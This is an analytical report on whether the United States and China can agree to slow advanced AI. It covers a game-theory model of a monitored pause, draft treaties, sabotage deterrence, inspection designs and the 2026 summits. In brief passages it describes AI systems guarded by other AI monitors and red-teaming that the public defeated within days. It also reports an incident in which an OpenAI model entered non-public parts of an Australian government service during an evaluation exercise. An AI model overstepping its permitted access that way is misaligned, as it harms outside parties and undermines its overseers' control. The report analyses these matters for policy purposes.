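The dates depend on the assumed payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption, and the methods described above have no measured discovery rate to compare with 0.032 a month. The finding that a growing stock of chips shortens the response window is much more secure than the figure of 18.9 months.

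In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced stage first. The follower's temporary lead is therefore worth having only if a government can use it in the meantime, for example to gain a military advantage. In the model, the follower also has a fixed window of 12 months in which it could catch the leader cheating. If that window shrank too, the agreement might last only until month 12.4.

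The model has only two countries and no companies, and its monitors never raise a false alarm. A third country that carried on alone could make the pause pointless for both. The model also covers only one round of decisions, so it omits the repeated dealings that could make cooperation easier.

Perhaps the largest omission in Gan's model is that it counts only the money inspections cost, and not the secrets they expose. Coe and Vaynman argued that rivals often refuse inspections because of those secrets, and a data centre may do military work alongside the work under inspection. Daley fears that better monitoring could make this worse. Records of when chips are idle might reveal how reliable a country's computing is, and future AI might learn more from stored records than anyone expects. A government that feared this would share less, and its rival would then demand more access. In Gan's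 model cheaper monitoring always helps, but if each discovery also exposed more secrets, the overall burden of monitoring could grow as the technology improved.

Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. With these methods, inspectors might learn only that a training run stayed below the limit. Daley considers it unproven that monitoring can separate evidence from secrets this cleanly when a state is trying to defeat the monitoring.

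### The motives it requires

The governments in Gan's model give no weight to each other's citizens, and each pauses only because it expects to do better by pausing than by racing. If the model's numbers are roughly right, an agreement on AI would not require people to care about foreigners.

Even with monitoring, an AI agreement would require some trust. Racing remains a stable outcome after both countries have paid for monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better to advance too. If there is only just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that is certain its rival will pause does equally well by pausing or advancing, so the slightest doubt makes advancing the better choice.

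With more monitoring, a government can be less sure that its rival will pause and still do better by pausing itself. If the chance of discovery within the window rises from 32 to 40 per cent, pausing is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to pause. At a 49 per cent chance of discovery, that threshold falls to 36 per cent, but monitoring then costs as much as the agreement is worth. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the countries must still convince each other that they mean to comply.

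The governments must also want to survive more than they want to dominate. If control were worth 8 to each of them instead of 4, the payoff from a successful secret advance would rise from 3.2 to 6.4, but the payoff from cooperation would rise only from 2.5 to 4.3. The response window would then have to be at least 8.9 months, and the agreement could last only until about month 11.

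## Proposed institutions for coordinating on AI

Before inspectors can report breaches of an agreement on AI, governments must settle what it forbids, who punishes a breach and when the limits end. The most complete draft is a treaty text that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, and Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other writers would rely on threats of sabotage, an inspection agency or a joint laboratory.

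| Design | Who takes part | What it limits | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chips | Members, with sanctions first and force last | When members think superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps after decades |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then other countries with AI programmes or chip factories | The speed of progress, and secrecy about research | Each country at home, while rivals can destroy its new data centres | Superintelligence in 2040, or later if it is still unsafe |
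| Amodei's proposal | Companies under American law | Dangerous models, and the use of new models to build the next ones | The American government, with outside testers | Each wait ends after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it |
| Threatened sabotage | Any state able to attack a rival's AI project | Attempts to dominate through AI | Each state for itself | No agreed end |
| Inspection agency | States that sign a treaty | Whatever the treaty forbids | Inspectors report and members punish | As the treaty provides |
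| Joint laboratory | States that share the project | Frontier development anywhere else | Members | As members decide |

### MIRI's draft treaty

Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join later, but a small Council could change the rules faster. If waiting would be dangerous, a technical body could adjust the limits immediately for 30 days, unless the Council objected.

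The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the approval threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold.

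These limits would soon become too loose if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching the same level of capability takes only a third as many operations each year as it did the year before. At that rate, in just over four years, a run small enough to need no approval could match the capability of a run at the upper limit today. A single discovery can also bring years of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

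The treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so inspectors could interview many of them. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or publish this research anywhere in the world.

Scher and colleagues concede that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. But anyone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing would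 consider a halt of several decades an enormous loss.

The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would lead a system for deciding which AI the rest of the world may build, and officials would track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. If it is many decades away, people would live under surveillance for years and gain little from it.

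### Countries left out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Stopping superintelligence is a weakest-link goal, like eradicating smallpox, because one reckless project anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint.

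MIRI proposes to attract other countries with technical help and access to members' computing clusters. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of AI services from those countries. As under the Montreal Protocol, countries that stayed out would lose more trade as more countries joined. The restrictions would be especially powerful for AI because the United States, China and their allies control almost the whole chip supply chain, and an outsider's existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

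If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy its hardware. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries have dealt with nuclear programmes they wanted to stop. But North Korea built its bomb despite severe sanctions, and the rest of the world has lived with it. On MIRI's view of the danger, a single failure of that kind with superintelligence could kill everyone.

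### Plan A

Plan A aims to slow AI down without stopping it for long. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's designers expect a long halt to fail because agreements between rivals tend to break down. They also calculate that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips might gain a decisive lead after a little over a decade.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They put almost all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and companies publish their AI research. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Around 2035 they pause once their systems match the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The systems stay in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries monitors them. Superintelligence follows in 2040, but the pause can last longer if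 the safety problem is still unsolved.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A has no global regulator. Each country supervises its own companies, and the others check that it does. Other countries receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Many governments might want more say over a technology that could put most of their citizens out of work.

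Plan A would publish the dangerous research that MIRI's treaty would suppress, partly so that no company or president gains sole control of the most capable AI. In *AI 2040*, the group's account of the scenario, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would spread power among more companies, but the two governments would still control the supply of chips.

Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed after several years, the countries might race with 10 or 100 times as much compute as before. Plan A therefore allows each side to destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement. These data centres could contain switches that the rival controls, or be built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack would not hit the rival's territory.

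This threat may become harder to believe as AI takes over the economy. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a public dividend funded by AI supports the rest. Destroying the data centres would then cut off most people's income. Fear of that would discourage cheating, but it would also make governments hesitate to punish small violations.

The scenario addresses the complaint about lost benefits by predicting very fast growth. Output rises by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and countries later limit themselves to one doubling a year. No economy has ever sustained such growth for long. The figures are a prediction about what expert-level AI could do, and the agreement might have to hold with much smaller gains.

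Plan A's designers estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Kokotajlo thinks adoption would still leave about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Together, these estimates give a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that governments adopt such a plan and avoid a catastrophe.

### Faster progress and the 2029 date

The scenario assumed that, without an agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Four months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its designers moved their forecasts much earlier. They all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

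That is roughly the level at which Plan A would pause in 2035. If they are right, an agreement in 2029 could come more than a year after the systems whose development it was meant to slow, and negotiators would have to control models that already existed. Scher and colleagues warn that this is more intrusive than preventing the models from being trained, because inspectors would also have to restrict how people use them.

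The shorter forecasts leave little time to build the monitoring equipment, which Astral Codex Ten says would take one to two years. Work that began in November 2026 might finish between late 2027 and late 2028. Until then, any agreement would have to rely on visiting inspectors and simpler checks.

Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause together as soon as possible and governments should negotiate afterwards. This reorders the main elements of Plan A, in which the agreement comes first and allows several years of controlled progress before the pause.

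The new forecast rests mainly on one estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's AI progress had become about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised if progress had been as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times that rate. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion. Less than three months earlier, they had given such a large speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. The exact year is therefore very uncertain, but a plan that cannot begin until 2029 now looks risky.

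Some people concerned about AI have given up on policy altogether. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this defeatist and premature in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. A country can at least start passing its own laws without another country's consent.

### Amodei's national rules

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposed legislation would let companies keep developing AI under closer supervision. They would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, a training run or a model's use inside the company.

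The most novel part is a speed limit: a company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. The wait is meant to keep each AI system from building its successor faster than people can understand what is happening. An agency could make the wait much longer.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued the practice. These estimates are uncertain and come from a model that had just failed to predict the recent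 speed-up, but they suggest that the first version of the rule would have a small effect.

Even a five-month delay would use up most of the American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months, if Chinese companies kept their pace. Kokotajlo points out that they might not be able to, because Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American work. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

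Lifland supports the outside tests and evaluators, but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. A country cannot gain that much time through national rules without giving up its lead, so an international agreement would probably still be needed. Amodei also favours coordinating with China while keeping American export controls on chips, but puts much more hope in careful development at home. So they disagree mainly about how difficult the safety problem is.

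Another objection concerns who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) agreed that unregulated competition is dangerous but argued that Anthropic was winning the race and that the industry should not police itself. The November proposal partly meets this objection by giving the government power to overrule companies, but legislators would still have reason to consult people who do not profit from the rules.

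### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without signing anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

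In Gan's model of a pause, a threat to restart development isn't credible if a race would be too dangerous. A threat of sabotage is more credible in that case, because sabotage stops the dangerous project instead of adding a second one.

But sabotage depends on noticing the project in time, and a bomb cannot destroy an algorithm or a model that has been copied elsewhere. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could also start a war. Leaders would have to act on uncertain intelligence about how close a rival was to success, and a false alarm could be as dangerous as missing a real threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and building data centres far from cities. Agreeing on such rules would already take governments part of the way to a treaty.

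### An inspectorate or a joint laboratory

Leaders of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Such an agency would leave AI development to companies and states, and check that they obeyed agreed limits. Like the nuclear agency, it could report violations but would depend on governments to punish them.

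The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* accepts that nuclear agreements are a good model for setting limits and preventing misunderstandings, but doubts that anyone could enforce similar limits on AI. Bomb programmes need rare materials and visible factories, while AI knowledge is spread around the world and nobody can take it back. Within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

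This example shows that export controls are not fully effective, but phone chips are very different from the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training requires. Inspectors can count the specialised chips, at least in large data centres. The objection about knowledge is stronger, because no agency can take back a better algorithm once researchers know it.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends rules that countries would follow even if their rivals did not, such as crisis hotlines and a requirement that a human approve every use of lethal force. A hotline clearly fits that description, but the requirement for human approval may not, since an army that waits for approval could lose to one that does not. Neither measure would do much about a company that loses control of its AI during development.

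A joint laboratory would go further than an agency by removing the competition. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international project that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This would simplify inspections, as Baruch's plan would have for atomic energy. Members could also spend more on safety without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

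Finke points out that the project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that if it succeeded it could become powerful compared with any single member. That gives governments a reason not to create it. A single project would also make a break-in or mistake more damaging, because there would be no second project with an independent design. Plan A avoids this by keeping several companies, but it then has to keep them from racing.

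### AI tools for bargaining and checking

AI could make some of these arrangements easier to negotiate. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests systems that simulate thousands of hours of bargaining to find terms both sides would accept, monitor compliance impartially, or search private records for a specific threat without revealing anything else. These tools would be most useful when governments want a deal but can't find one, or fear that inspectors will learn too much. They would not help if a government preferred to race. 80,000 Hours also warns that a country with better negotiating tools could gain an unfair advantage. For an agreement on AI, each side would also have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the system that checks them both.

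### When the limits should end

Governments may refuse to join an agreement if they cannot see how it would end. In a July 2026 study of arms and environmental treaties, Finke found none that specified the conditions under which its work would be complete. Most only specified how a country could leave. This omission would matter more in an AI agreement, because under most proposals development is meant to resume.

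The most meaningful conditions for ending a treaty are the hardest to check. MIRI's treaty might end once AI safety researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed that their methods worked for superintelligence. Governments could argue for a long time about whether that had happened. A fixed end date is easy to check, but reaching it wouldn't show that AI development was safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to restart at full speed.

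Simple safety tests can mislead too. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers on all ten test tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A period without accidents is also weak evidence, because it covers only the AI in use under the limits. Someone who wanted the agreement to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

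Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them by the deadline, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which countries committed to research before they agreed on cuts. With AI, Finke would impose the limits first, because the technology moves much faster.

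This gives the organisation time to learn, but also gives leverage to a government that wants to race. If every member had to approve both the conditions and the extension, any one of them could end the agreement by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would make the agreement harder to block but might lead others to stay out.

Five years is also far longer than the 19 months that cooperation lasted in Gan's main example, and MIRI's halt might have to last several decades. Cooperation for either period would probably require cheaper monitoring or a limit on the growth of compute.

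Finke would let a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The clause covers cases where an outsider suddenly becomes a serious competitor, and Finke would drop it if no outsider could become one. MIRI's treaty would make a departing country spend 12 months helping to disable its AI chips, and members could still attack its AI projects afterwards. This is much safer for the remaining members, but a government would have to accept before joining that it will probably never be able to leave with its AI programme intact.

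## Which priorities are shared, and what has been agreed on AI so far

No two governments have adopted any of these designs. But the United States and China share some aims, and their leaders discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Rivals can share an aim without sharing values when failure would hurt both. How far each can rely on the other to pursue that aim depends on what the other could gain by cheating and whether anyone would notice.

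### Aims that rivals hold in common

| Aim | Why rivals share it | What might tempt a country to break it | Could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping control of AI systems | An AI that escapes could harm anyone | Precautions slow developers down | Only with access to the developers |
| Denying dangerous AI to terrorists | Every government is a possible target | Openly published models win users abroad | Yes for published models, hardly at all for security against theft |
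| Keeping humans in charge of major military decisions | A machine's mistake could start a war | Automated forces react faster | Hardly at all |
| Reporting serious incidents | A rival could mistake an accident for an attack | Reports reveal failures and secrets | Only if it learns of the incident in some other way |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not commit its signatories to any limits. Each government has a selfish reason to keep its own systems under control whatever its rival does, but racing each other may lead them to take less care than they would like.

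Scientists have agreed on more specific wording. At a meeting in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from Beijing proposed "red lines" for AI. They said, for example, that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists did not speak for their governments, and people who attend such meetings are usually worried about AI already. Their wording also leaves a lot undefined. Companies already use AI to build better AI with their managers' approval, so the first red line would mean little until someone defined "approval".

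In 2004, long before the present AI boom, the UN Security Council, with American and Chinese votes, required every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In 2025 both governments extended this concern to AI. The American government wrote in its AI Action Plan that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens, and Chinese officials warned in a safety framework that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

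They differ over the means. China is courting other countries with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Anyone, including a terrorist, can download an openly published model, and nobody can recall the copies. But publication also lets American testers check from outside China whether a Chinese model helps with weapons. Their test comes too late for that model, but the two governments could agree on tests for developers to run before publishing, which would be easier to verify than most other promises about AI.

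A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is much harder to check. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use them, but neither country can inspect the other's command system. Both may keep the promise anyway, since a leader has little to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. Leaders have more reason to let machines control drones or missile defences, where waiting for a person to decide could lose a battle.

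### The September summit and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They signed nothing on AI there, as suggested by the headline of Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Former American officials told Chow's newspaper that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Americans a good reason to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman described the same difficulty with weapons inspections.

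The first talks on AI between China and the United States took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the US. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which confirmed the talks but gave no details of what the negotiators said about AI.

Xi then visited Washington, where the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November for the next round. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)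 reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

China calls its talks with the United States a dialogue on AI, while the White House calls them a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Superintelligence usually means systems far beyond any that exist, so a negotiator could exploit the difference to narrow the talks.

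The incident channel is the most concrete result of the summit, but as of mid-November, public statements had not covered who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also describes an incident from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about an accident like this, in which the victim was a third country and the harm seems to have been small.

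Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A communication channel between countries could help, but it could also fail. Suppose AI systems from one country break into another's networks ten times, and eight of the break-ins are accidents while two are deliberate attacks. Without a channel, the victim should assume a 20 per cent chance that any given break-in is an attack.

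| What the other government reports | Chance of attack if it reports an accident | Chance of attack if it reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the eight accidents, and no attacks | 0 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Six of the eight accidents, and both attacks disguised as accidents | 25 per cent | 0 per cent |

Honest warnings would prevent most false alarms, but they would also make silence look more threatening. If the attacker lied, a warning would be slightly worse than no warning. The victim therefore needs a way to check warnings, such as records of what the system did, but those records might reveal how the system works.

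Chinese officials seem to have noticed some of these gaps. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a post from early October by an account linked to Chinese state television, which had spoken to people involved in the talks. The post's practical aims for November are to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Rules like these would let each side say when the other had broken them. But the post shows only what some people on the Chinese side hoped to discuss.

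Even a well-designed channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention this. Shared methods would help prepare for a treaty, because inspectors need tests that both sides accept, but exchanging them would not commit anyone to act on the results.

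### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondary source, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but other accounts are more modest. A Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), reports Trump saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump's call for cooperation, but described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders probably agreed that guardrails should exist and left their content for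 later.

Bessent described a more definite promise the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. Later in the same interview, he spoke only of launching major military operations. The first version would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, but the second would allow it once a general had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. As it stands, an army could break it without outsiders being able to tell.

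At a three-way summit on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the declaration as a recycled vow, since Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said the same in 1985. That describes the text fairly, but a vow of this kind can come before a firmer agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty with inspections two years later because their governments went on negotiating about particular missiles.

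It is doubtful that the promised November session took place. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry declined to say when the dialogue would first meet, as Wallstreetcn also reported. No date was public on 17 November, and a week later Abiri's article still described the session as due that month. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their officials may have met privately, but there seems to be no public report of a separate session, an agenda or a result. The September round is the only one of the two governments' AI talks that both the calendar and the Chinese commerce ministry can confirm.

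### Cooperation alongside competition

Trump has resisted broader rules throughout. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi instead urged safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but also that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because a government can want its rival to report accidents and still refuse any limit that would make it lose the lead.

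Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was still the H200. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

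Judging by Gan's model, such controls could make a later pause easier to keep. They also require officials to find out who is using large data centres, which is part of what inspectors would need to know. But China had no say in the controls and gets nothing in return for them. The Chinese government may see American talk of shared safety as a way to protect America's lead. If it does, it would put more money into its own chip factories, whose output outsiders would find harder to track. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thinks the two governments should build trust by starting with easier matters, such as farm trade. The leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

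### What 193 countries could settle

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with US-China talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In August 2025, the UN's 193 members agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

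The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not tell governments what to do. When the General Assembly approved its members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

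The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments had limited it in advance to non-military AI and given it no power to impose obligations. Its chairs summarize the discussion, and governments can use the summaries when they review their wider agreement on digital technology. So the members could agree to keep talking and on which scientists would advise them, but not on how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

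The panel may matter more than the dialogue. A government that sees little danger in an AI race has little reason to stop racing, and a panel with Chinese and American members could bring the two countries' estimates of the danger closer together. Chemists did something similar for the ozone layer, but they had only one well-understood reaction to explain, and American officials accepted their findings. The American government has rejected the AI panel, so the panel will have more trouble persuading it.

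### Pressure from inside the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask their own companies to stop first, which is how people behave in an assurance game. The request was well chosen because the methods for checking a pause are still the least mature part of any agreement.

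The letter also bears on whether inspectors could check compliance with a pause. They would depend heavily on staff willing to report a secret project, and the letter shows that more than a thousand people were willing to disagree publicly with the pace of their own industry. But signing a letter with many colleagues is much safer than exposing an employer, and no comparable letter has come from Chinese laboratories. If American employees would report a breach and Chinese employees would not, the United States might fear that a pause would bind only its own companies.

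Two months later, Amodei called for a slowdown, and other company leaders backed him. Karpf and the Trump administration both criticized the call, Karpf because he thought a company winning the race should not write its rules, and the administration because it wanted American companies to keep their lead. The executives set no date for all of them to slow down and no test of whether they had, so nobody could have shown that they broke their word.

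Companies would also have legal trouble making such a promise on their own. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like a cartel even if its purpose was safety. A government could remove this obstacle by requiring the slowdown or granting an exemption. The executives therefore need the US government to take the action their employees asked for.

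### What the public wants

Surveys find wide support for caution, although the answers depend on what people think they are choosing between.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Americans | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80 per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 Americans | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64 per cent said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
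| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China | Who should regulate AI? | About three quarters wanted international laws |
| Center for Long-term AI, Beijing, 2023 | 566 people in China | Do you support a six-month pause on training the largest models? | About a quarter did, and a few more wanted a longer pause |

Gallup's question is the most informative of the American ones because it mentions a trade-off. The Future of Life Institute's survey is less informative because the institute campaigns for limits on AI, and few people would say that they want a dangerous technology before it is safe. Neither survey asked what Americans would want if China kept developing AI. Someone who prefers safety to speed may change their mind if slowing down would let China take the lead.

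The Chinese figures are weak evidence. The Beijing centre's survey was small and ran online a few months after ChatGPT appeared. About nine in ten of its participants wanted ethical and safety rules for large models, so they seem to have supported regulation much more than a pause. The Melbourne survey was far larger, but people can want international laws against fraud or fake videos without wanting any limit on how capable AI becomes.

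Trust in regulators may be scarcer than support for rules. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The median was 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

As with climate change, a poll about a joint commitment would be more useful than one about AI in general. Pollsters could ask Americans and Chinese people, in the same words, whether they would accept slower AI progress if inspectors confirmed that the other country had slowed down too, and then ask each group to guess the other's answer. If most people in both countries said yes but expected the other country to say no, their leaders would have more room to negotiate than those leaders think.
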